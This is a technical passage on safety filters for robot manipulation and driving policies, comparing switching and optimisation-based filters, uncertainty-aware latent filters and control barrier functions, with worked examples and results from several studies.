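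A small change in a filter's risk limit can make a robot stall far more often. In the simulated task with one green and two red blocks, Nakamura and colleagues first ran the base policy, trained by reinforcement learning, without a filter. It toppled a red block in 36% of 50 runs and succeeded in the rest. They then added SQRL, an older method in which a critic estimates the risk of a violation and a filter blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, violations fell to 28% and 4% of runs stalled. With a limit of 0.05, violations fell only to 22%, while 70% of runs stalled and 8% succeeded.

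Their own filter did better, with 20% violations and no stalls. They take this as evidence that it is less sensitive to such settings, but they report results at only one threshold, 0.4, so the comparison cannot show whether it is. Anyone deploying a switching filter should plot violations and stalls over a range of thresholds before choosing one.

### Careful and risky demonstrations

On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues applied the same filter to two diffusion policies. They trained the careful policy on 100 demonstrations in which a person grasped the bag by the middle and lifted it without spilling. For the risky policy, they recorded 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside, so the policy learned a dangerous motion from recordings that contained no spills.

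Each policy ran 15 times with the filter and 15 times without it, not counting attempts in which the gripper missed the bag. The careful policy lost one sweet in its 15 runs whether or not the filter was on, so the filter did not interfere with it. As the previous section reported, the filter prevented most of the risky policy's spills. It also made the remaining spills smaller. Without the filter, the risky policy often spilled about 85% of the bag, while the worst filtered run spilled 24%.

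These results show that a filter can leave a good policy alone and still restrain a bad one. For the risky policy, though, the team measured how often and how much the arm spilled, but not how many bags it lifted. In later trials with a policy that had learned both grasps, the switching filter often stopped the arm from lifting the bag.

### When switching raises the failure rate

The training data for the bag filter included the kind of spill the filter had to prevent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) examines what happens when the base policy leads the robot into situations that the world model's training data covers less well. The paper's filter is UNISafe, mentioned briefly in the previous section.

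In their simulated task, an arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The base policy in the results below is a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations. The plain filter is the latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues used on the bag. In the harder setting, the blocks vary in size, weight and friction.

| Setting | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
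|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Normal | plain | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| Normal | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| Hard | none | 17% | 58% | 25% | 0% |
| Hard | plain | 18% | 62% | 20% | 6% |
| Hard | UNISafe | 38% | 31% | 31% | 22% |

In the normal setting, the plain filter did worse than no filter. If each rate comes from 1,000 runs, as in the paper's main test, a rise from 44% to 51% would rarely happen by chance. The smaller rise in the harder setting could more easily be due to chance.

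The likely cause is the world model's training data. Seo and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 recordings of a different policy, which had learned the task by reinforcement learning. With that policy as the base, the plain filter reduced failures from 41% to 30%. The diffusion policy moves differently, and the world model's average error on the diffusion policy's unfiltered runs was about 90 (in the units of its training loss), compared with 59 on runs of the policy it was trained on. Where the predictions are poor, the critic tends to overrate unfamiliar actions. In the harder setting, the team's image sequences show the plain filter reacting only when the stack was already unstable, then making an abrupt movement that brought the block down. An intervention like that can topple a stack that might have stayed up under the base policy alone.

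A simpler simulation shows how a world model can fail to predict danger. A car had to avoid two regions, but the model's training data contained no recordings of a car entering one of them. For a drive into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump out and continue somewhere safe. A critic that learns from such predictions will give the drive a good score.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

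UNISafe adds a measure of how much the world model knows about an action. In the block task, five small networks each predict the next latent as a probability distribution $p_k$, with a mean and a spread. They learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights, so they tend to agree on familiar actions and to differ on unfamiliar ones. The measure is

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k),$$

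where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same distribution, both terms are equal and $u$ is zero, even if that distribution is wide. An outcome that is random but well known therefore does not count as unfamiliar.

Separating disagreement from ordinary randomness reduces stalls. Seo and colleagues also tried a version without this separation. With the policy trained by reinforcement learning, that version left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for UNISafe. The failure rates were similar (18% and 20%).

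The team set the limit $u_{\max}$ by conformal prediction, as in *AnySafe*, using 100 held-out recordings. With at least 95% probability, 95% of the steps in a new recording from the same source will then fall within the limit. This controls false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't bound how many unfamiliar actions the filter misses.

The new margin is negative for a visible failure and also for a prediction beyond the limit:

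$$\tilde\ell = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\right\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The value then comes from the same equation as before. Because the value looks ahead, the filter intervenes before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer avoid unfamiliar territory, and the fallback learns to steer back towards situations that the world model can predict.

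If even the fallback's action has a $u$ above the limit, UNISafe stops the robot and asks for human help. On a real arm playing Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower, the filter still worked when the team changed the colour of the target block. It halted the robot when the camera images differed greatly from the training images. Halting is safe only if the tower does not need support at that moment.

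The team also compared the filters on the real Jenga arm by replaying 50 recordings of a person's movements that had brought the tower down. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe. To make the comparison fairer, the team had raised the plain filter's threshold to 0.2, against 0.05 for UNISafe, but a higher threshold could not make up for wrong scores. Like the tomato replays in the previous section, this test does not show whether a policy could go on to finish the task.

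UNISafe helps most where the training data have gaps. In a car simulation with 1,000 expert recordings that stayed out of danger and only 50 random ones, the plain value misclassified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. With 500 or more random recordings, the two were equally accurate. UNISafe gives no warning when all the networks make the same mistake, as on the slippery patch in the previous section.

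### Outcomes that depend on luck

Even in a familiar situation, a world model can be unable to predict what will happen, because the cameras do not show how heavy or slippery a block is. The plain filter scores an action by its average predicted outcome, so a likely good result can outweigh a possible bad one. In the task with the tilted orange block, Seo and Bajcsy varied the green block's weight, friction and bounciness without giving these values to the robot. A diffusion policy trained on 500 successful demonstrations failed in 42% of runs without a filter and in 40% with the plain filter.

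Their own filter, LUCID, scores an action by its worst plausible outcome. During training, a second network distorts the world model's predictions to make the outcome as unsafe as possible, while the critic and the fallback learn to handle the distortion. To keep the predictions realistic, LUCID requires them to stay close to the originals and not lead into unfamiliar latents. Failures fell to 24% and successes rose from 55% to 63%. When the team removed the limit on unfamiliar latents, failures fell further, to 11%, but the robot never completed the task. Seo and Bajcsy report that LUCID reduced failures on a real arm from 44% to 13%.

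### The same unsafe action again

A filter can prevent a failure without completing the task. In the normal setting of the block-pulling task, UNISafe lowered the failure rate by 29 percentage points, but safe successes rose by only 5 points and unfinished runs rose by the other 24. The harder setting had a better balance, with failures falling by 27 points and successes rising by 21.

A switching filter can leave a run unfinished if the base policy keeps proposing the action that the filter blocks, which is the loop described in the first section. The diffusion policies for the bag receive only the arm's position and the two latest images from each camera, so they have no record of earlier overrides. The loop can therefore continue if the fallback moves the arm back to an earlier position.

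For example, suppose that in the five-state bag task from the previous section, the base policy always tries to grasp the closed end and lift it, and the fallback always takes the action with the highest score.

| Threshold | First blocked action | Fallback's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | raising the bag further (score −1) | lower the bag | the arm raises and lowers the bag for ever |
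| 2.5 | lifting the closed end (score 2) | let go of the bag | the gripper grasps and releases the bag for ever |
| 3.5 | grasping the closed end (score 3) | keep the gripper open | the arm never touches the bag |

No threshold in the table lets the arm finish the task. A higher threshold only makes the arm fail at an earlier stage, because the filter can block the closed-end grasp but cannot produce the open-end one. A human operator would notice the resistance and try the other end.

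How long the fallback keeps control also matters. The filters in this section reapply the rule at every step, so the base policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes. The fallback could instead keep control for a fixed time, or until the safety value reaches a release level above the threshold. In the five-state task, with a threshold of 0 and a release level of 4, the fallback would lower the bag and let go of it before the policy resumed and chose a new grasp. A few rounds may be enough if the policy sometimes picks the open end, but if it always picks the closed end from that position, the delay only makes each round longer.

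### Signs in the logs

An engineer can't recognise these loops afterwards from the robot's executed actions alone. At every step, the log should also record the base policy's proposed action and its score, even when the filter blocked the proposal.

In a stall, the log shows a long, unbroken series of overrides while the proposal hardly changes and the arm barely moves. In an alternation, short overrides recur at fairly regular intervals as the score keeps crossing the threshold and the arm retraces the same few centimetres. Both usually last until time runs out. Averages alone may not reveal these loops. With UNISafe and the diffusion policy in the normal setting, the filter overrode 38% of steps and the average run grew from 87 to 150 steps. Either loops or one long, useful detour would produce such numbers.

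A filter that reacts too late overrides the policy rarely, and shortly before a failure. Seo and Bajcsy use a measure that reveals this, the failure rate among runs in which the filter intervened at least once. For the plain filter over their diffusion policy, this rate was 71%, compared with 40% across all runs. For LUCID, the rate among runs with an intervention was 27%. The measure favours filters that intervene often, because they also intervene in many runs that would have gone well anyway. It is best read together with the share of runs that contain an intervention.

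They also record how much the learned safety value rises after each intervention. With the plain filter, it rose by 0.12 on average, yet most of those runs failed. If the critic overrates a dangerous state, the value can rise when the fallback moves the robot there. The measure is still useful for spotting a fallback that makes matters worse, as happened with another base policy in the same task, where the value fell by 0.12 on average.

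If the logs show loops, engineers can change the base policy as well as the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes training the task policy by reinforcement learning with the filter in place. Training then includes the results of every override, so the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. This works provided that the same filter stays in place at deployment. The paper's filter first searches for a nearby action that the critic accepts and switches to the fallback only when it finds none. With a pure switching filter, the policy would have less to learn from, since every blocked action in a given state leads to the same response. A diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations would also need an extra stage of reinforcement learning with the filter running.

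## Building a filter that corrects the action by optimisation

A switching filter discards the whole proposed action even when only part of it is dangerous. An optimisation-based filter keeps as much of the action as safety allows. At every control step it solves

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a - a_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to a safety constraint on } a,$$

where $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the base policy's action. If that action already meets the constraint, the smallest change is zero and the robot executes it as it is.

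Which action counts as closest depends on the units. An arm's action mixes centimetres with degrees, so engineers have to decide how many degrees count as much as one centimetre. They often divide each dimension by how much it varies in the recorded data. Writing the constraint is harder. Engineers use a control barrier function, a planned trajectory, or a limit on the score from a safety critic.

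### Slowing down near the edge

A control barrier function $B(s)$ is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter lets $B$ fall, but only in proportion to what is left of it:

$$\frac{d}{dt}B(s) \ge -\kappa\, B(s).$$

Suppose $B$ is the distance between a robot's hand and a person's arm, the policy commands the hand's velocity directly, and $\kappa$ is 2 per second. The hand may then approach the arm at up to 20 cm/s when it is 10 cm away, and at up to 10 cm/s when it is 5 cm away. If the policy outputs a velocity of 50 cm/s towards the arm and 30 cm/s sideways when the hand is 10 cm away, the filter reduces the approach speed to 20 cm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

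This problem is easy to solve because the rate of change of $B$ depends linearly on the action. That holds for any system of the form $\dot s = f_0(s) + G(s)\,a$, which control engineers call control-affine. The condition then becomes $c^\top a \ge b$ for some vector $c$ and number $b$ that the software computes from the current state. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, and standard solvers handle small ones quickly. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, the solution is a formula:

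$$a_{\text{exec}} = a_{\text{nom}} + \frac{\max(0,\ b - c^\top a_{\text{nom}})}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\, c.$$

The filter moves the action in the direction $c$ by just enough to meet the constraint.

For a robot that acts in discrete steps, the condition is $B(f(s,a)) \ge \alpha B(s)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 50 commands a second, $\kappa = 2$ corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.96$.

A barrier function is valid only if every state in its safe set has an action within the motors' limits that satisfies the barrier condition. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example in which this fails. A cart on a line must stay between −1 and 1, its acceleration cannot exceed 1, and the task rewards it for leaving that range. The filter uses a barrier function based on a simplified model in which the cart can change its speed instantly. With a gain $\kappa$ of 3, the filter accepts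 a speed of 1 at a distance of 1/3 from the edge, but the cart needs a distance of 1/2 to stop from that speed. None of the runs stayed safe, even from starting states where safety was possible. With a gain of 0.5, 99.95% of runs stayed safe, but the cart moved slowly towards the edge and earned less reward than with a filter built on the exact barrier function.

The smallest correction can also stop the robot before it reaches its goal. Suppose the goal is directly behind a round obstacle and the proposed velocity points straight at the obstacle's centre. This velocity has no sideways component, so the filter only shrinks it towards zero, and the hand stops in front of the obstacle even though a small detour would have reached the goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes such unwanted resting points,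 along with endless cycles, as a known side effect of these filters. Its method tunes the controller and the filter together, which removed stable resting points in its obstacle-avoidance simulations. The method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not carry over directly to a diffusion policy.

### Planning a safe continuation

A predictive safety filter does not need a barrier function for the whole state space. It plans a short trajectory at run time to check that the robot can still stay safe after the next action:

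$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{N-1}} \lVert a_0 - a_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } s_{k+1} = f(s_k,a_k),\quad \ell(s_k) \ge 0,\quad s_N \in \mathcal{S}_N.$$

Only the first action, $a_0$, has to resemble the policy's proposal. The remaining actions can brake or retreat, since they are included to show that a safe continuation exists. The robot executes $a_0$ and plans again from the new state.

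The last condition requires the plan to end in a set $\mathcal{S}_N$ from which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as the states in which an arm is at rest with nothing about to hit it. Without this condition, a one-second plan could end with the arm moving at full speed a centimetre from a wall. With it, if the next planning step fails, the robot can still follow the rest of the last valid plan and then hand over to the known controller. This backup can fail if the model used for planning is inaccurate.

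*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding such a set is very hard for a walking robot, so its filter for the four-legged Unitree Go2 does without one. The base policy receives desired footholds and turns them into joint commands. The filter simulates the planned footholds in a full physics engine, about 150 simulation steps ahead. If it predicts no collision, the policy receives the planned footholds unchanged. Otherwise, the filter tries 512 random variations of the next five footsteps, moves its plan towards the better ones and repeats this three times. The policy then receives the first foothold of the improved plan.

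The search is slow, so the filter updates the footholds only three times a second, while the policy runs 50 times a second. Foothold planning can be slower than joint control, but the delay would matter more for an arm near a moving person. The search penalises collisions heavily but doesn't forbid them, so the filter can still return a plan that includes a collision. The robot can also miss the foothold it was given. In simulated clutter, the robot still touched obstacles during about 30 time steps per run. Filters that used a barrier function or reachability, and modelled the robot as a unicycle, did worse. All obstacle positions came from a map and were exact.

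The filter starts its search from a single nominal plan. Other predictive filters, covered in a later section, compare several proposals from the policy. For the bag of sweets, a predictive filter would have to run the learned world model on every candidate plan, which is slow.

### A limit on the critic's score

The safety value from the second section can serve as a barrier function. By its definition, $V(s) \le \max_a V(f(s,a))$, so the safest action never lowers the value, and every state in the safe set has a permitted action. The safety critic $Q$ already contains the effect of the action, so the filter doesn't have to predict the next state. *State-action control barrier functions* proposed barrier functions of this kind in 2023. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) gives as their main advantage that software can check candidate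 actions without running each one through a model of the dynamics. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, combined the idea with a critic learned by reinforcement learning. Nakamura and colleagues then used it on camera images, in a filter they call LatentCBF. Their constraint is

$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(V(z) - \epsilon\big).$$

Here $z$ is the latent from the world model and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for errors in the critic. The filter computes $V(z)$ as the critic's score for the fallback policy's action. The number $\alpha$ sets what share of the current safety reserve, $V(z) - \epsilon$, must remain after the action.

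Take $V = 0.40$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$. The reserve is 0.35, and an action has to score at least $0.05 + 0.85 \cdot 0.35 = 0.3475$. If the base policy proposes an action with a score of 0.20, the optimisation-based filter corrects it. A switching filter with a threshold of 0.05 lets it pass. The required score depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Required score | Proposed action with score 0.20 |
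|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | passes |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | corrected |
| 0.85 | 0.3475 | corrected |
| 0.95 | 0.3825 | corrected |

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the required score approaches $\epsilon$, and the optimisation-based filter intervenes at the same point as the switch. The two then differ only in the replacement action. Suppose the proposed action scores 0.02, the fallback's action scores 0.40, and the score rises evenly between them. The switch executes the fallback's action. The optimisation-based filter with $\alpha = 0$ moves the proposed action only about 8% of the way towards the fallback's, which is enough to reach the required score of 0.05. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the required score approaches $V$, so only the safest action qualifies and the robot can hardly do its task.

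With an exact, undiscounted critic, the constraint also limits how quickly the reserve can shrink. After $k$ steps, at least a fraction $\alpha^k$ of it is left. In the example, ten steps could use up at most about 80% of the reserve, leaving a value of at least 0.12. Discounting and learning errors weaken this guarantee.

The optimisation-based filter therefore intervenes earlier than a switching filter with the same critic and $\epsilon$, and usually more often, but each change to the action can be smaller.

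### A critic with nothing between safe and unsafe

All of this assumes that the critic gives different scores to safe actions that bring the robot closer to danger and safe actions that don't. A critic built on a yes/no failure classifier may not. Suppose the classifier scores every safe image at 0.75 and every spill at −0.75. The undiscounted safety value is then 0.75 wherever the robot can still avoid a spill and −0.75 everywhere else, so the critic can only return these two numbers. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the required score in a safe state is 0.645. Actions that score 0.75 pass and those that score −0.75 fail, as they would with a threshold of 0.05. Changing $\alpha$ makes no difference, and the filter reacts at the last moment, as a switching filter does.

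Real classifiers aren't quite this flat, and discounting adds some slope. But Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated car, even when they computed the value on a grid rather than learning it. In their example, all the sampled steering actions scored similarly high when the margin was a classifier, but about half scored noticeably lower when the margin was smoother.

They also prove a bound on the steepness of the value. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $L_\ell$ and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant $L_f$, then the constant of the discounted value satisfies

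$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}, \qquad \text{provided that } \gamma L_f < 1.$$

The proof compares the values of two nearby states. If the present margin determines the value, the two values differ by no more than the margins do. If the future determines it, the bound also includes the difference between the next states, weighted by $\gamma$. A smoother margin therefore lowers the upper limit on how steeply the value changes.

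The theorem shows that a smooth margin is enough to give a smooth barrier function under certain assumptions. It does not show that a smooth margin is necessary, although the paper's abstract presents it as proof of that. The theorem assumes an exact state and deterministic dynamics, and it requires $\gamma L_f < 1$. With the discount of 0.995 used in training, $L_f$ has to stay below about 1.005, so the distance between two nearby states can grow by at most about half a percent per step. Contact easily breaks this condition, because a gripper that closes a millimetre further to one side may miss the bag altogether. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that latents may not satisfy the assumptions and treat the theorem as a motivation for their method.

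The critic's training data cause a separate problem. The critic usually learns from actions generated by the fallback policy. A fallback that avoids spills may never grasp the bag, so the training data may contain few grasps. At run time, however, the filter has to score the base policy's grasps and small variations on them. A switching filter also scores the proposed action, but it only checks whether the score passes the threshold. An optimiser compares many actions and will pick one that the critic scores too highly if that action is close to the proposal.

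### Adding a slope and showing the critic the task

To obtain a smoother margin, Nakamura and colleagues keep the same yes/no labels and change how the margin network $\ell_\mu$ learns from them. They borrow a training loss from a type of image generator, the Wasserstein GAN, in which one network learns to tell real images from generated ones. Their loss has two parts in addition to the usual penalty for scores with the wrong sign:

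$$\lambda_{\text{w}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[\ell_\mu(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\ell_\mu(z)]\Big) + \lambda_{\text{gp}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla \ell_\mu(\hat z)\rVert - \beta\big)^2\Big].$$

The first part pushes the scores of safe and failed examples apart. The second part, the gradient penalty, keeps the slope of the score close to a chosen value $\beta$ at points $\hat z$ on straight lines between a safe latent and a failed one. A sudden jump in score between the classes makes this penalty large, so training spreads the change over the whole distance. The sign penalty is still necessary because adding a constant to every score would leave the other two parts unchanged, but zero would no longer mark the edge of the failure set.

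In the car simulation, the largest change in the margin between consecutive time steps fell from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, and the margin still classified states about as well as before. But the slope comes from distances in the latent space, and no labeller has judged which of two safe bags is closer to spilling. A point halfway between the latents of an intact bag and a spill may not correspond to any real scene. The extra slope helps the optimiser only to the extent that the encoder places near-failures close to failures.

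The team generates half of the critic's training runs with the base policy so that the training data covers the task. Each of these runs starts from a recorded image. The base policy produces a chunk of 16 actions from it, and the world model predicts the results of the first eight. Because the policy produces the actions in one chunk, it doesn't need new camera images, which the world model would otherwise have to generate. The runs stop after eight steps because the predictions get worse further ahead.

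This procedure slightly changes what the critic learns. $Q(z,a)$ is defined for a robot that acts as safely as possible after $a$, but in the runs generated by the base policy, the training target uses that policy's next action instead. The scores for task actions should therefore be somewhat too low when the policy is heading towards an unsafe state, which makes the filter more cautious. On the real arm, a critic trained without these runs permitted erratic movements and spills in 20% of trials with a fixed lifting motion.

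### Searching 7,600 actions

A learned critic is not linear in the action, so the filter cannot use a quadratic program. Nakamura and colleagues instead score many candidate actions, discard those that violate the constraint, and execute the remaining candidate closest to the proposed action. For the simulated car, which only steers, 27 candidates are enough: 25 evenly spaced turn rates, the proposed turn rate and the fallback's.

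An even grid over the arm's six motion dimensions would be too large, since ten values per dimension would give a million combinations. The team instead places 400 candidate actions on each of 19 straight lines. Some lines run from the proposed action to the fallback's action, in all six dimensions, in position only, in rotation only or along one axis. Others reduce the proposed motion towards zero, start at the fallback's action or sweep through typical values along one axis. One line shrinks only the vertical motion, so the search can remove the upward part of a lift. The search may miss the closest permitted action if it requires some other combination, such as a slight turn to the left with a slower lift.

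Scoring all 7,600 candidates takes 9.6 milliseconds on a professional graphics card. The team also tried predicting the next latent for each candidate and scoring the predicted latent, which took 41 milliseconds for ten candidates and 115 for 30. With 50 candidates, the card ran out of its 48 GB of memory.

Zhang and colleagues train a network to output the correction directly instead of searching for it. In one test, with a simulated car rewarded for driving in circles, the network kept all runs safe. A search over 1,025 actions with the same critic kept 97% safe and was 18 times slower. However, the network learns its corrections in advance, so changing $\epsilon$ or $\alpha$ in such a filter could require more training, whereas a search can use the new values immediately.

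### Where the 45% comes from

Nakamura and colleagues tested both remedies on the simulated car, with a diffusion policy that drove safely in only 41% of 100 runs. The previous section gave the result for their new critic. The full comparison also includes a critic trained on the ordinary classifier. The table shows the average change to the turn rate and the share of safe runs:

| Filter | Classifier critic | Critic with gradient penalty |
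|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1.5 (97% safe) | 2.0 (100% safe) |
| Optimisation, $\alpha = 0.7$ | 1.3 (96% safe) | 1.3 (100% safe) |
| Optimisation, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 1.3 (97% safe) | 1.1 (100% safe) |

The team reports that its method makes interventions 45% smaller. That figure isolates the effect of the filter type by comparing the method's average of 1.1 with the switching filter's 2.0 on the same new critic. It is also fair to compare the whole upgrade. Switching was less abrupt with the old critic, so a builder who replaces both the switching filter and its old critic would reduce the average from 1.5 to 1.1, or by about 27%.

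The table supports the argument about flat critics. The average change was the same for both values of $\alpha$ with the classifier critic, but with the smoother critic the higher $\alpha$ gave smaller changes on average, probably because the filter began to steer earlier.

These averages count only the steps at which a filter intervened, so making many small corrections lowers a filter's average. The paper does not report how often each filter intervened in these runs. The changes also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.

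### Racing drivers

Oh and colleagues measured how often each filter intervened. In a racing simulator, 83 people drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit with one other car on the track. The margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to the other car, whichever was smaller. After five minutes without help, 29 people drove for ten minutes with an optimisation-based filter, 29 with a switching filter and 25 with no filter. Both filters used the same critic, which had been trained in the simulator for over three weeks.

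The optimisation-based filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter. Its average change to steering, throttle and brake was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305. It is unclear from the paper whether these averages include the steps without an intervention. If they don't, both filters made nearly the same total correction per minute, but the optimisation-based filter spread it over more steps.

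Drivers with the optimisation-based filter felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than those with the switching filter. They also left the track less often than drivers without a filter. They had fewer accidents than the switching group, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show a clear gain in safety over switching. Lap times did not differ significantly either.

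A generative policy would not benefit in the same way. Drivers can adapt within minutes when a filter keeps braking before a bend, and these drivers also saw on-screen arrows showing each correction. A diffusion policy that receives only the two most recent images cannot learn from earlier corrections during a run. Small corrections can help such a policy only by keeping the robot closer to the motion the policy generated.

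### Following the critic's slope

If the critic has a useful slope, a filter can follow it instead of scoring thousands of candidates. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, correct the actions of flow-matching policies this way. When the score of the proposed action is negative, the filter repeatedly moves the action a short distance in the direction in which the score rises fastest:

$$a^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{Proj}\left(a^{(k)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_a Q(s,a^{(k)})}{\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a^{(k)})\rVert}\right).$$

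The projection keeps the action within the robot's limits. The step size $\eta$ is 0.05, and the filter stops when the score reaches zero or after ten steps. Ten steps change the action by at most 0.5, although the filter does not search for the closest permitted action. The critic, its gradient and the correction together take 2.8 milliseconds.

Ahmed and Begum's critic predicts the lowest margin the robot will reach if the base policy itself stays in control, which is different from a safety value. A negative score means the policy is likely to fail from here. The margin combines three scores: whether the object is in the camera's view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and how well the gripper is placed for a grasp. A small network changes the weights of these scores during the task, since the gripper inevitably hides the object as it closes. They collected about 500 runs,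 40% of them failures, in a visual replica of the scene made from 100 photographs.

They had to shape the critic to give it a useful slope. One part of the training loss penalises high scores for actions far from a demonstrated one, so moving uphill leads back towards the demonstrated action. A second measure limits how steep the critic can get. Starting from 200 unsafe states, gradient steps reached a safe score in 20% of cases with neither measure, in 35% with the steepness limit alone and in all cases with both.

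They also trained a critic of the same design on plain safe/unsafe labels. It recognised unsafe states well, but 97.4% of its gradients in the unsafe region were close to zero, and following them produced a safe action only 6.9% of the time. Ahmed and Begum judged these corrections with a critic of their own, so the comparison may favour their method. Still, the result fits the problem described above, that a critic can classify states well without giving an optimiser useful gradients.

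On a real arm, a flow-matching policy had to pick up a sweet, and in another task put it in a bowl, after the team had moved the objects by up to 5 cm or turned them by up to 30 degrees. The policy alone succeeded in about 20–25% of runs. These rates are approximate because some of the printed percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of runs. With the filter, the policy succeeded in all 50 runs of each task, though the true failure rate could still be about 6%. The method failed with larger displacements.

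In these tests, the filter improved task success, whereas the switching filters in the previous section often left tasks unfinished. The critic probably helps by favouring actions from which the policy can complete the task. But the filter counts every likely task failure as a violation, so it has no separate safeguard for a person's hand unless a builder adds one to the margin.

Ahmed and Begum restrict the method to deterministic policies. For policies that sample their actions, they suggest correcting the average of several samples. But the average of two modes can lead the robot into an obstacle that each mode avoids, as described in the first section. Correcting a single sample would avoid this, but the next sample could come from the other mode.

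### When no action qualifies

An optimisation problem may have no solution, but the filter must still send the motors a command. With the critic-based constraint, the builder can tell when this will happen, because the highest score any action can reach is $V$, and $V - \epsilon \ge \alpha(V - \epsilon)$ holds only if $V$ is at least $\epsilon$. With $V = 0.02$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the required score is 0.0245, but no action can score above 0.02. When $V$ is at least $\epsilon$, the search for the arm always finds a permitted action, because the fallback's action is among the candidates.

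If no candidate action qualifies, LatentCBF executes the fallback's action in full. It behaves like a switching filter in the most dangerous moments, so its fallback needs the same testing as a switching filter's. TAIL-Safe stops correcting after ten gradient steps even if the score is still negative, so the builder must choose what the robot does next. When a predictive filter finds no new valid plan, it can follow the rest of its last one.

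Another option is to accept that harm has become unavoidable and limit it. Zhang and colleagues define harm as the margin with its sign reversed, so a critic $Q_h$ predicts the worst harm to come, and positive values mean a violation. They train their correction network to minimise

$$\lVert a - a_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ Q_h(s,a) + \delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a safety allowance and $\lambda$ is a large weight. If some actions are permitted, the second term vanishes for them and the network looks for the closest one. If none is, the term is positive everywhere, and a large $\lambda$ leads to the action with the least predicted harm. For a perfect minimiser, the excess harm is at most the square of the largest distance between two actions, divided by $\lambda$. The weight has to be large enough in practice too. When the team cut it to a quarter in the cart example,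 almost no runs stayed safe.

They tested the filter on a simulated humanoid that someone pushes towards a protected area, which stands for a person. The robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the area. It stayed out of the area in 85.5% of 4,096 runs, compared with 84.5% for the best barrier-function filter, a difference that could be due to chance. In runs where every method failed, the robot went 15 cm into the area on average with this filter, compared with 17 to 18 cm with the barrier-function filters and 25 cm without a filter. The real robot also fell away from a stack of boxes after a strong push, but they report no statistics for the hardware tests.

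Limiting harm in this way requires a margin that measures how bad a failure is. Penetration depth measures this for collisions, although it ignores the force of the impact. A yes/no spill classifier gives one lost sweet and an empty bag roughly the same score, so a filter built on it cannot reliably favour the smaller spill. Fixing this would require labels for how much was spilled in each recording.

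## Comparing the two filters on one diffusion policy

The evidence so far that optimisation gives smaller corrections comes from a simulated car and from people in a racing simulator. Testing whether smaller corrections help a diffusion policy finish its task requires running both filters on the same policy, which Nakamura and colleagues did with the bag of sweets. Their result depends heavily on what they counted and where each trial started, so this section describes the measures before the result.

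### Four outcomes of a trial

A trial has four possible outcomes, since it can complete the task or not and violate safety or not. A success rate and a violation rate alone don't show how many trials were both safe and complete. In *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark that tested four robot policies, 23.90% of all runs completed the task but violated the safety requirement.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, placed an optimisation-based filter over π0.5. The filter uses a barrier function to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm away from an object that the task doesn't involve. On 1,600 simulated episodes with a stationary object, the task success rate hardly changed, at 60.0% without the filter and 61.6% with it. The four outcomes, worked out from the published rates, changed a great deal:

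| Outcome | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and safe | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Complete, with a collision | 44.9% | 8.8% |
| Safe but not complete | 1.5% | 21.9% |
| Collision and not complete | 38.5% | 16.4% |

More than a fifth of the filtered episodes stayed safe but did not finish the task, and neither the success rate nor the collision rate shows this. A collision here means that the object moved by more than 1 mm, so very light touches count.

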